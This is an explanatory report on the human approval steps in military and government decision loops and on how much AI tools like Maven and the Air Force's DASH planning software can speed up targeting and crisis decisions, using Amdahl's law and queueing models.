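# Human steps in military and government decisions, and how far they limit AI's speeding up of crises

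## What a decision loop is and where people sit in it

A decision loop is the repeated sequence from noticing an event to acting on it and seeing the result. Armed forces and governments go through such loops all the time. A crisis decision is the choice at the centre of a loop when they are under threat, with high stakes and limited time. Over the past decade or so, militaries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in the loop, mostly to collect and sort information and increasingly to propose responses. Much of the rest of the loop still depends on people. A *human step* is a part of the loop that cannot finish until a person has read, judged, agreed to or authorised something. How far AI can speed up a crisis depends largely on these steps.

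### From a missile launch to a response

Suppose a satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor at sea, in an area where no country has announced a launch. This sensing takes seconds and requires no human action. Software turns the detection into a track (a position, speed and heading) and sends it to a warning centre.

Analysts then have to work out whether the sensor has detected a missile test, a satellite launch or the start of an attack, or has malfunctioned. They compare the object's track with known flight profiles, check whether radar shows the same thing, and look for other signs of an attack, such as bombers leaving their bases. Computers can do much of the comparing, but the launching government's intent is harder to judge because no sensor measures it.

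Meanwhile staff officers prepare courses of action, which are detailed options for a commander that specify which forces do what, when and with which weapons. Here the options might include shooting the missile down, putting forces on alert, striking the vessel that fired it, telephoning the other capital, and waiting. Legal advisers and senior officers review the options, and someone with the authority picks one. If that option relies on allied forces or bases, an allied government may have to agree as well. The order then goes to the units, whose crews check that it is genuine before they carry it out.

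The last step in the loop is feedback, when the government learns whether its interceptor hit, or whether the other side has answered the telephone or moved its own forces. Even with AI, the first government can't shorten some of the waiting at this stage, because the other government is running its own loop, in which the first government's response is a new event.

### Boyd's loop and what it leaves out

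This sequence is usually called the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide, act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in the Korean War, developed it in the 1970s, at first to explain air combat. Raska (2025) recounts in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that Boyd had observed that pilots who got through the four phases faster than their opponents gained a decisive edge. In the missile example, sensing is the observe phase, interpreting is orient, choosing and approving an option is decide, and giving and carrying out the order is act.

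Air Force officers tend either to love or to hate Boyd, who published almost nothing, as Hankins (2018) notes. He spread his ideas through lectures and briefing slides. According to *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, a Balloons to Drones article by a critic of Boyd, much of their appeal came from one example, the ratio at which American F-86s shot down MiG-15s over Korea. The usual figure is 10:1, and Boyd used an early form of the loop to explain it. That is narrow evidence for a theory of how whole armies and governments ought to decide, but Raska traces the theory's influence into the US Army's field manual of 1982 and the Marine Corps' *Warfighting* manual of 1989. From the mid-1990s it also influenced network-centric warfare, a set of ideas for linking sensors, headquarters and weapons so that a whole force could decide faster than its enemy.

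Boyd's theory became simpler as it spread. INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, describes "the shorter OODA loop always wins" as a common over-simplification of his work. His own account put orientation at the centre. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, contrasts the simple four-step circle with the version in Boyd's last major briefing, of 1995. In that version, culture, past experience and new information all shape orientation, which in turn shapes what people notice, choose and do. On that reading, a commander who has misunderstood the situation gains nothing by deciding and acting faster.

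Some of the critics Johnson surveys think the loop offers little beyond air combat, and very little for a problem such as nuclear brinkmanship; others complain that nobody could prove it wrong. Boyd's defenders reply that he meant it as an analogy for how commanders adapt to the unforeseen, not as a tested theory. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) make a narrower complaint that bears more directly on AI. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, they point out that the loop leaves out planning, exit criteria (the conditions under which an operation should stop) and delays inside the command system, and so makes speed look like the aim. They build instead on the Dynamic OODA loop, a revision by the Swedish researcher Berndt Brehmer that includes the delays. Including them seems right, because a model without delays cannot show what happens when AI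 removes some of them and leaves the others.

### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

Military writers sort decisions into three levels, which differ in who decides and how long the decision usually takes. The times below are rough.

| Level | Typical decision | Who makes it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Whether to fire at an incoming missile | A crew or the commander of a small unit | Seconds |
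| Operational | Which targets to strike across a region in the coming days | A theatre headquarters | Hours to days |
| Strategic | Whether to go to war, escalate, stop or use nuclear weapons | A head of government, usually with advisers | Minutes to weeks |

A strategic decision is about whether to use force, use more of it, or use none. Lower levels decide how to strike a given target. The time available for strategic decisions varies so widely because it depends on the event. A missile in flight leaves minutes, while a blockade or a build-up of troops on a border may leave weeks.

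Faster action at one level need not speed up decisions at another. A ship's gun that reacts in half the time does not shorten a cabinet meeting, though it may well make one necessary. If a destroyer's crew shoots down an unidentified missile within seconds, two governments then have to deal with the strategic consequences. Johnson argues that confining AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its effects on strategy, partly because low-level disputes can have large consequences and partly because the line between a machine's prediction and a commander's judgement tends to blur. Simpson and colleagues argue that a command system must not only win battles but also recognise when starting one would be a proportionate response.

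### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in relation to an automated system. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. On a warship, for example, the air-defence computer tracks a missile and recommends an interceptor, but an officer must press the button to launch it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

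Some weapons already predict where a threat will be and shoot without waiting for an order. White (2026), of the US Army War College, gives the example of the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. Whether the ship's crew is on the loop or out of it depends partly on how much time they have to intervene. *The Evolution of the Loop* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) uses the term "cognitive compression" for the shrinking of the interval between sensing and action, to the point where a person can hardly intervene in any meaningful way. A supervisor who has a stop button but only half a second to use it is out of the loop in practice, even though the definition still places them on it. A faster system can therefore change a person's role without anyone deciding to change it.

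Most of the AI that bears on crisis decisions is in *decision support systems*, software that gathers data, proposes options or ranks targets, and leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s. Early ones worked through elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. In Boyd's terms, they mainly help with observation and orientation by merging scattered reports into one picture, and they can then help with the decision by generating and ranking courses of action. One example in the paper is MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and uses models to pick out and track objects. According to Palantir, it also alerts users when conditions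 they have set are met and takes questions in plain English. The US military's Maven Smart System is a better-known decision support system.

There is no universal definition of an autonomous weapon, but the most cited one comes from a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who quote this definition in *Meaningful Human Command*, add that autonomy is a matter of degree, since a machine may steer itself and find objects without being able to attack them.

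The distinction between advising and attacking matters for law and for responsibility. It also shows where the human step lies, since a decision support system stops and waits for a person, while an autonomous weapon does not. It is a much weaker guide to how much the person contributes. Hepworth and colleagues observe that even software that only displays a picture of the battlefield affects what a commander thinks. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system frames its options can undermine careful judgement, and they also mention automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A person in the loop can therefore have full authority to refuse a recommendation and still add little to the decision except the time it takes to approve it.

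### How much faster, and whether faster is better

*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI may cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still moves at a human pace while a person makes the decision. If people account for twenty minutes of an hour-long loop, the loop still takes twenty minutes even when AI makes every other step instant. How far human steps limit the speedup therefore depends on how much of the loop's time they take and whether they stay where they are in the loop.

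The second part is open because the pressure to remove human steps is real. The Cipher Brief argues that an adversary may let its machines run the entire cycle, and that a side which insists on human review could then lose before the review is over. It argues this only for a limited class of decisions, above all in cyber defence, and accepts that people should keep making most others. White describes a subtler alternative, in which a person sets in advance the conditions under which the machine will act, rather than deciding in the moment. This keeps the human step but moves it to before the crisis, when nobody knows what the crisis will look like.

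Whether a faster decision is better depends on the level at which it is made. For the crew of a ship under attack it usually is, because a late answer is as bad as none. Higher up the chain of command, speed has drawbacks. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, grants that AI speeds up operations and gives commanders a better view of events, but lists fabricated outputs, misclassifications and reasoning that nobody can inspect among its weaknesses. Stress and organisational pressure already make people's decisions less reliable, and short deadlines make this worse and leave less time to catch errors.

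They are also most likely where the stakes are highest. Johnson notes that machine predictions get worse when data are sparse, and gives the example of nuclear war, which offers very little to learn from. Simpson and colleagues similarly fear that a command system could be tuned so thoroughly for speed that it would fail to recognise an unexpected event and keep issuing rapid recommendations.

White bases his warning on the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in the American stock market within minutes, faster than anyone could step in. He then imagines two nuclear-armed states with automated responses. A glitch in one side's sensors sets off a pre-emptive action, and the other side's machines react before any leader knows that a crisis has begun. This is a thought experiment, and a market differs from a war in that the exchange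 can halt trading for everyone at once. Still, it shows a drawback of racing to be quicker than the enemy, since in many crises a government wants its opponent to back down, and the opponent needs time to notice a signal, argue about it and reply.

Delay can also improve the information. Ten more minutes of radar tracking might show that the unidentified rocket at sea was putting a satellite into orbit.

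## How one slow step limits the speed of the whole

Making one part of a process faster can save, at most, the time that part used to take. Gene Amdahl, an American computer scientist, applied this idea in 1967 to computers with several processors. A program runs faster when processors share its work, but some parts have to run one after another, and extra processors don't speed those up. Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for the whole program. It also applies to a headquarters where software drafts the plans and people approve them.

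### Amdahl's law

Suppose a decision loop takes a time T from start to finish, and its steps run one after another. AI makes some of the steps s times faster. Before the change, those steps took up a share p of the total, so they lasted pT, and now they last pT/s. The rest of the loop still takes (1 − p)T. The new total is T × ((1 − p) + p/s), and dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole loop:

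S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so S approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it. This limit depends only on 1 − p, the share of the time that AI does not speed up.

In a hypothetical decision loop that lasts an hour, planning takes 16 minutes and human steps take the other 44: 14 for analysts to judge what has happened, 12 for lawyers to review the options, and 18 for the commander to weigh them and give an order. If software makes the planning 120 times faster, planning takes eight seconds and the whole loop takes 44 minutes and 8 seconds. That makes the loop only about 1.36 times as fast, and even instant planning would save just another eight seconds.

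The result is very different if AI can speed up nine-tenths of the hour (p = 0.9), leaving six minutes of human steps. The same 120-fold gain cuts the other 54 minutes to 27 seconds, so the loop takes 6 minutes 27 seconds, about 9.3 times as fast as the original hour. Even if AI cut those 54 minutes to zero, the loop would be only 10 times as fast, because the human steps would still take six minutes.

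| Share of the hour that AI speeds up (p) | Human steps that remain | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 120 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 44 minutes | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 0.50 | 30 minutes | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 6 minutes | 5.26 | 9.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 36 seconds | 9.17 | 54.8 | 100 |

In the first row, software that plans ten times faster delivers nearly all the possible gain, so better software adds almost nothing, while in the last row it still adds a lot. A measured gain in planning speed is therefore little guide to the speed of the whole loop unless someone also measures the human steps.

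*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI-assisted hardware design. If generating designs takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that generates them 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. The paper uses the equation to argue against a faulty extrapolation, not to deny that AI can bring large gains. That reading seems right for command decisions too.

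No published study appears to have applied Amdahl's law to command decisions. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes how humans limit speed, but gives no formula or timings. The observation predates today's AI. In 2003, when the US Air Force was fitting its aircraft with faster data links, Air & Space Forces Magazine named the target approval process as a key factor. The one-hour loop above is an illustration, and its timings don't come from a real headquarters.

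### Latency and throughput

Amdahl's law is about *latency*, the time one decision takes from start to finish. *Throughput*, the number of decisions completed in a given time, can be high even when latency is long.

The air tasking order, which assigns a day's missions to American aircraft in a campaign, shows how a slow process can still produce orders frequently. *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, a US Air Force thesis by Conner, Lambertson and Roberson, puts the time from first concept to execution at 72 hours. The headquarters still issues a new order every 24 hours because its staff work on up to five at once. The thesis estimates, from rough task times, that with five cycles overlapping, two of the teams would need twice their allotted staff at the busiest moments.

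Whether latency or throughput matters more depends on the decision. A head of government choosing whether to go to war has one decision to make, so latency is what matters. A headquarters running a large air campaign has hundreds, and may care more about throughput. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to office work with AI, contrasts it with Gustafson's law, a later rule from computing. Under Gustafson's law, people can use extra capacity to handle more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing a fixed problem sooner. Similarly, an AI planner that hardly shortens any single strike decision could still let a headquarters prepare many more of them.

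Somebody has to approve the targets. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that army leaders hope to use the system to reach a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. If one officer had to approve all of these decisions, each would get 3.6 seconds, though the figure is a goal and doesn't imply that one officer would approve everything.

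The number of approvers needed is the number of decisions an hour multiplied by the time each one takes, in hours. At 20 seconds each, about the length of some target reviews reported from Gaza, a thousand decisions an hour require 20,000 seconds of work every 3,600 seconds, or at least six people. At five minutes each, they require at least 84. Probasco puts the corps's targeting cell at roughly 20 people, who matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff to draw on in the Iraq war. If all 20 did nothing but approve a thousand decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds.

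These numbers are minimums because they assume that work arrives evenly and that people work at the same pace all day without pausing. The survey *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) notes that human operators' efficiency varies with arousal and fatigue, and reviews models in which a worker's speed depends on how busy they have recently been.

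Approvers also cannot save time by looking only at the mistakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who review AI output in fields such as software, law and medicine. They have to set aside time for every item because they cannot tell which ones are wrong without checking. The same is true of a list of proposed targets. A commander could check only a sample, but then most of the strikes would go ahead without a human check.

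The corps has made other parts of the process far quicker. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, passing a target digitally to a firing unit took 743 minutes in the first exercise in 2020 and less than one minute by 2024, so s is very large for that step. These times don't include how long an officer needs to decide whether the target is lawful and worth striking. If more targets now reach that officer each hour, there is less time for each.

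### Why queues grow

An approver who spends five minutes on each proposal can handle 12 an hour. If software sends 15, the backlog grows by three every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 24 proposals are waiting, and the next one to arrive has two hours of work ahead of it. The backlog stops growing only if the software sends fewer proposals, people review them faster, more people review them, or somebody discards old ones. In a war, many would expire while waiting because the target had moved.

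Waits become long even before arrivals reach capacity. Proposals tend to come in bunches, and an approver cannot save up the idle minutes between one bunch and the next. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study this with a standard result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They model an organisation whose staff check AI output, treat the staff as a single server, and assume that tasks arrive at random. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is then:

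wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task

Here ρ (rho) is the load, the work that arrives divided by the work the team can do. The letter c measures how much the time per task varies around its average, and is zero if every task takes equally long. The first factor has the largest effect on the wait. Suppose tasks average five minutes and vary enough that c is 1, which makes the middle factor 1 as well. The average wait is then five minutes at 50 per cent load, 45 minutes at 90 per cent, and more than eight hours at 99 per cent. Once the load reaches 100 per cent, the wait grows without limit.

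A shortage of throughput thus causes delay. A proposal that needs five minutes of someone's attention may wait most of a day for it. The 84 approvers in the earlier calculation could clear 1,008 decisions an hour, so with 1,000 arriving they would be working at about 99 per cent of capacity. A large team with a shared queue keeps waits shorter than one person does at the same load, because somebody is usually about to become free. Even so, the capacity to handle eight more decisions an hour would not absorb much of a surge.

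In 2010 Lo and Au, two researchers from Australia's defence science organisation, simulated something close to this in *Improving the Kill Chain for Prosecution of Time Sensitive Targets*. They modelled how an air operations centre deals with targets that may soon move or disappear, such as mobile missile launchers. The centre finds the target, confirms its identity, chooses a weapon, estimates the damage to bystanders, gets approval, strikes and checks the results. Lo and Au fed 25 targets at a time into the simulation at intervals ranging from 90 minutes down to five.

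The process developed a backlog when targets arrived more often than one every 30 minutes. The cause appeared to be a single person, the dynamic targeting officer, who coordinates the work on every target and was already busy all the time at that rate. Faster software elsewhere in the chain would only have delivered targets sooner to an officer who had no time for them. Lo and Au suggest assigning a team of several people to the role. Their published timings are fictitious, so the 30-minute figure doesn't describe any real headquarters, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact number.

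When the speed of each step varies, the whole chain runs slower than the average speed of its steps. Conner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players sit in a row, roll a die in turn, and pass that number of matchsticks to the next player. A player who rolls a six but has only two matchsticks can pass only two, so low rolls hold up everyone further along and later high rolls can be wasted. Each player rolls 3.5 on average, but fewer than 3.5 matchsticks per round tend to reach the end of the row. Similarly, a lawyer who could clear ten cases in a quiet hour will clear only four if the analysts have sent only four. Conner and colleagues add that a real headquarters can sometimes make up part of a delay by hurrying the later steps.

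### What raises or lowers the ceiling

The basic formula assumes that steps run in sequence and that human steps take a fixed time. Neither assumption holds in real headquarters, and this changes the limit on how much AI can speed up the whole process.

Steps can overlap. In the invented loop, the lawyers could review the options while the commander is studying them instead of beforehand. The human steps would then take 32 minutes instead of 44, and the ceiling would rise from 1.36 to almost 1.9. The limit on the loop is then its *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. But if the commander settles on an option before the lawyers find a problem with it, some of the work has to start again.

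Overlap between steps can also prevent AI from speeding up a decision at all. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives the case of output that was already ready before a compulsory review. If planners used to finish at 10:00 for a meeting at noon, finishing at 8:01 doesn't bring the decision forward, so the most that faster planning can speed it up is by a factor of 1, which is no gain. Holding the meeting earlier would help more than improving the software. This situation is probably common in governments, where ministers and allies meet at set times.

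Organisations can also shorten the human steps. Conner and colleagues found that a draft target list went through three "largely redundant" meetings before it reached the commander: a legal and coalition review, a meeting of representatives of the different forces, and a session for senior planners. Merging them would raise the ceiling without any AI. Software could also raise it by helping people judge, for instance by setting out the evidence for and against a target so that an analyst finds it sooner. If the 44 minutes of human steps in the invented loop fell to 22, the ceiling would double to about 2.7. Cutting 16 minutes from the human steps would save as much time as eliminating planning.

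Approving many things at once raises throughput. In the air tasking cycle, the air commander or a targeting board approves a day's list of targets in a single briefing, scheduled to take about an hour, so the whole list needs one human step instead of one per target. But batching can increase latency, because a target that turns up just after the briefing has to wait for the next briefing unless there is a faster procedure for urgent cases. The approver also has less time for each target. Hepworth and colleagues propose going further, with people commanding a whole mission instead of controlling each action, and decisions about execution left to the lowest possible level. One order could then cover any number of actions. This would greatly raise the limit on how many actions could be taken in a given time, but only because nobody would approve each one.

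Adding people raises throughput too, and shortens latency if the delay comes from a queue. It does little for a decision that is already on someone's desk, because six people take about as long to read a ten-page assessment as one person does. If they have to agree, they may take longer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, a rule from software projects that communication effort grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Six people form 15 pairs and 84 people form 3,486. Approvers who work on separate cases avoid most of this effort, but members of a cabinet do not. The law also assigns some steps to one person, so they cannot be shared among more people.

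The ceiling falls if AI gives people more to read. In the invented loop, suppose the planner produces twelve options instead of three, and everyone needs longer to compare them. Six extra minutes lower the ceiling from 1.36 to 1.2. Sixteen extra minutes make the loop eight seconds slower than it was before AI was added. Tucholski warns in *Future Command and Control*, an Air University article, that human decisions can get worse as access to information increases, contrary to what many advocates of networked command expect. A commander who notices this may well ask for more time.

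Missed errors have a similar effect. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still make the queue longer, because a few tasks come back and take very long to fix. In an invented example using their formula, a team gets four cases an hour, at random intervals, and handles each by hand in exactly ten minutes. With AI, checking a case takes three minutes, but one case in twenty contains an error that the check misses and that takes another 100 minutes to repair. The average time per case falls from ten minutes to eight, but the average wait in the queue rises from ten minutes to nearly 39.

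In their model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks and if checking its output and repairing missed errors take less human time in total than doing the work by hand. Producing drafts quickly is not enough. They also find that the rational response to a long queue is to shorten it by checking fewer outputs and spending less time on each check. Their model is of office work, where a faulty insurance claim can be repaired later, whereas a mistaken strike cannot. For irreversible actions, the number of errors that get past the reviewer matters more than the time AI saves.

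The slowest step may be moving forces rather than a human decision. Probasco mentions that the XVIII Airborne Corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which is very fast for a large force. If a one-hour decision comes before a 48-hour move, making the decision instant shortens the total time by about 2 per cent. The time spent moving troops by air and sea belongs in the (1 − p) part of the formula, along with the time taken by lawyers and commanders. A government that decides faster can start the move earlier, but the other side still has two days to notice and respond.

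A decision that requires no movement, such as an order to fire missiles that are already in range, has no such margin. The human steps may then take up most of the total time, and faster weapons increase their share. Watson (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that even hypersonic missiles and stealth aircraft depend on deliberate targeting cycles and established command authority. Commanders planning an attack with them still have to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected harm and take feasible precautions. If approval takes 40 minutes and the missile's flight takes 20, doubling the missile's speed only cuts the total from 60 minutes to 50.

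## What AI has already shortened: sensing, analysis and planning

Before anyone can approve a strike, staff have to gather sensor data, work out what it shows and prepare options. AI has made much of this work faster, but it is hard to establish how much faster because the public evidence is uneven. The US Air Force has timed planning in a series of experiments, but most of the figures for sensing and analysis come from officials or the company that makes the software.

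### From sensor data to a marked target

Sensing starts with drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written reports, and should end with a list of objects, each with a position and an identity. Sensors collected material quickly long before AI, but people took a long time to review it, and often nobody did. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and no one watched the footage. When AI reviews material that nobody used to look at, there is no earlier review time to compare with AI's.

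Analysis turns those objects and reports into a judgement about what is happening. Analysts used to consult several systems, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the founding director of Project Maven, the AI programme that the Pentagon started in 2017. He recalled in March 2026 that people had spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If those shares were exact, software that gathered everything instantly would make the work about 33 times as fast, and human judgement would take up all the remaining time. But Cukor was giving these figures from memory rather than from measurements, and he ran the programme that built the replacement for the older systems.

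Maven Smart System, which came out of that programme, combines data gathering, analysis and part of the planning in one interface. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. It shows them on a single live map, so an analyst can move between radar, video and intercepted signals without changing programs. Computer-vision models, which learn from examples to recognise objects in images, scan the satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts then review the labels.

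A user who selects one of the boxed targets sees which aircraft or other weapons could hit it, how far away they are, how soon they could strike and how much fuel they would need. An algorithm ranks these options. The user chooses one, the request goes up the chain of command, and after the strike the same sensors show the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

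More recently Palantir, the main contractor, has added large language models that let analysts ask questions in plain English and search for patterns across thousands of detections. These features have run on Claude, a model from Anthropic. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the limits on Claude's use.

An unnamed official at the agency that handles American satellite intelligence told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures without saying what "targeting speed" covers. It could mean the time per target or the number of targets per day, and the difference matters for a crisis decision. The clearest before-and-after comparison is still the Army's own timing of how long it takes to pass a target digitally to a firing unit, a step that involves no judgement.

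CSIS also states that the system can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour, but cites no error rates. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. An analyst who had stopped looking closely at the yellow boxes would probably have missed the decline.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven measures staff, not time. The XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people for targeting, compared with more than 2,000 behind the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity.

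The comparison comes from a case study of how the Army developed the software, for which Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. She gives no timings or error rates for the comparison and does not define the performance that the two cells had in common. The 2003 cell was working in a war, while the corps was practising in exercises that start with simple simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

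The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The 20 people were in the corps's cell, whereas the 2,000 supported the earlier one. Others have blurred this distinction when repeating the claim. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that 20 people did work that had required 2,000. They also date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

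Even if the ratio is right, it does not show that any single target got through the process sooner, because the gain could be entirely in throughput.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

Planning turns a set of targets, the available forces and the commander's intentions into courses of action. The US Air Force has compared people and software at this task in short experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), three of them in 2025. In the first, the average time to make a decision fell sevenfold, according to Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory (Dayton Daily News, *Air Force advances AI tools*, 2026).

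DASH-2, held that summer, covered the step of choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do this unaided, then had two weeks to build software to help them. Major General Robert Claude gave the results to reporters, and they appear in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The software therefore finished about 120 times faster, and was about 400 times faster per option, at 0.8 seconds each compared with 320 for staff. The planning figures in the previous section's hypothetical hour come from this experiment.

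Some of the software's plans would not have worked. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Claude gave the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for cloudy weather. Such errors are subtle and take expertise to spot. He blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better, but said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

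The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable official account, in which the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". In one case, 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. Both accounts can be true if the staff also produced many unworkable plans, but the department gives no score for the staff.

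The experiment compared crews with and without the software, but the published times are for the software alone and leave out what the crew did with its options afterwards. If a reviewer spends one minute on each option, the staff's three plans are ready after 19 minutes and the software's ten after 10 minutes and 8 seconds, so the software is less than twice as fast. If each review takes about two and a quarter minutes, the software is no faster than the staff. With one-minute reviews of only three of its ten options, the software would be about six times faster, but someone or something would have to choose the three.

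Checking takes longer when AI generates more options. Two of the companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking one company's solutions at a minute each would take over 100 hours.

### Who judged the plans in DASH-3

The third experiment, in September 2025, set harder problems. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to deal with situations such as a damaged air base, an unexplained electromagnetic signal or a Navy vessel adrift. In the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The software, described in the account as "up to 90% faster", took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

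These times are not quite consistent. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves nearly two minutes, and getting below one minute requires a cut of about 95 per cent. Depending on which figure is right, the software was roughly 10 to 20 times faster, or a little more, well short of the 120 times in DASH-2. The plans were also more complicated, because they had to account for risk, fuel, routes and which aircraft would fly together.

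The quality scores are more surprising, because they suggest that the best software made fewer mistakes than trained officers. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports many caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot or misremembered much of it under pressure.

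Before the test that produced the 97 per cent score, the company's developers put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the software. Nobody has published how long that took, and the software's time of under a minute does not appear to include it. In a real crisis, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the forces or the commander's guidance changed, unless the data arrived in a usable form.

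Neither article identifies who judged whether the plans were viable. Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force evaluated them. Neither article says how many plans the judges marked, how long they took, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The comparison also favours the machines, because it sets the best tool against the human crews as a whole. The other tools' scores would show whether 97 per cent was typical or a lucky match between one product and one set of problems.

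DASH-3 also did little to test the errors that Claude had described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added it by hand through events such as an airfield closing. A tool could therefore score 97 per cent and still choose the wrong sensor for a cloudy day. But the crews scored 48 per cent, so human plans need checking too, at least when the problem is new and time is short. A fast and mostly sound draft helps an officer who would otherwise start from scratch. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

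Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. His team counts 13 steps in producing an executable plan, and generating courses of action is one of them. By Amdahl's law, the time taken by the other 12 limits how much any of these tools can speed up the whole process.

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of the steps together. One tool identified and sorted the objects in incoming data, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia says that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the software. This is one officer's account, the analysis was still under way, and his team had a week's practice by then. But it covers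 work that people finished, as the sevenfold figure from the first DASH seems to, so five to seven times faster is probably a better guide than 120 times to what a crew gains from such tools. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a further DASH in the summer of 2026, but contains no times.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Planning a single strike is a small part of running an air campaign. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the air tasking order's 72-hour timetable to the Vietnam War and find it still in a 2024 Air Force manual. Even when everything works, an aircraft strikes its target three or four days after a headquarters issues guidance. Their study of where AI could help is a forecast, since the system they propose does not exist.

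| Stage | Hours before flying begins | What comes out | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | The air commander's directive | The study leaves this stage aside as mainly strategic planning |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A ranked list of targets | One current record replaces spreadsheets and slides |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master plan that assigns weapons, aircraft and crews | People still choose the weapons; software drafts the schedule |
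| Producing the order | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and its instructions | Software fills in the details; people review them |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | The flights themselves | The study leaves this stage aside |

A sixth stage, assessing the results, runs during and after the flights and feeds into later target lists.

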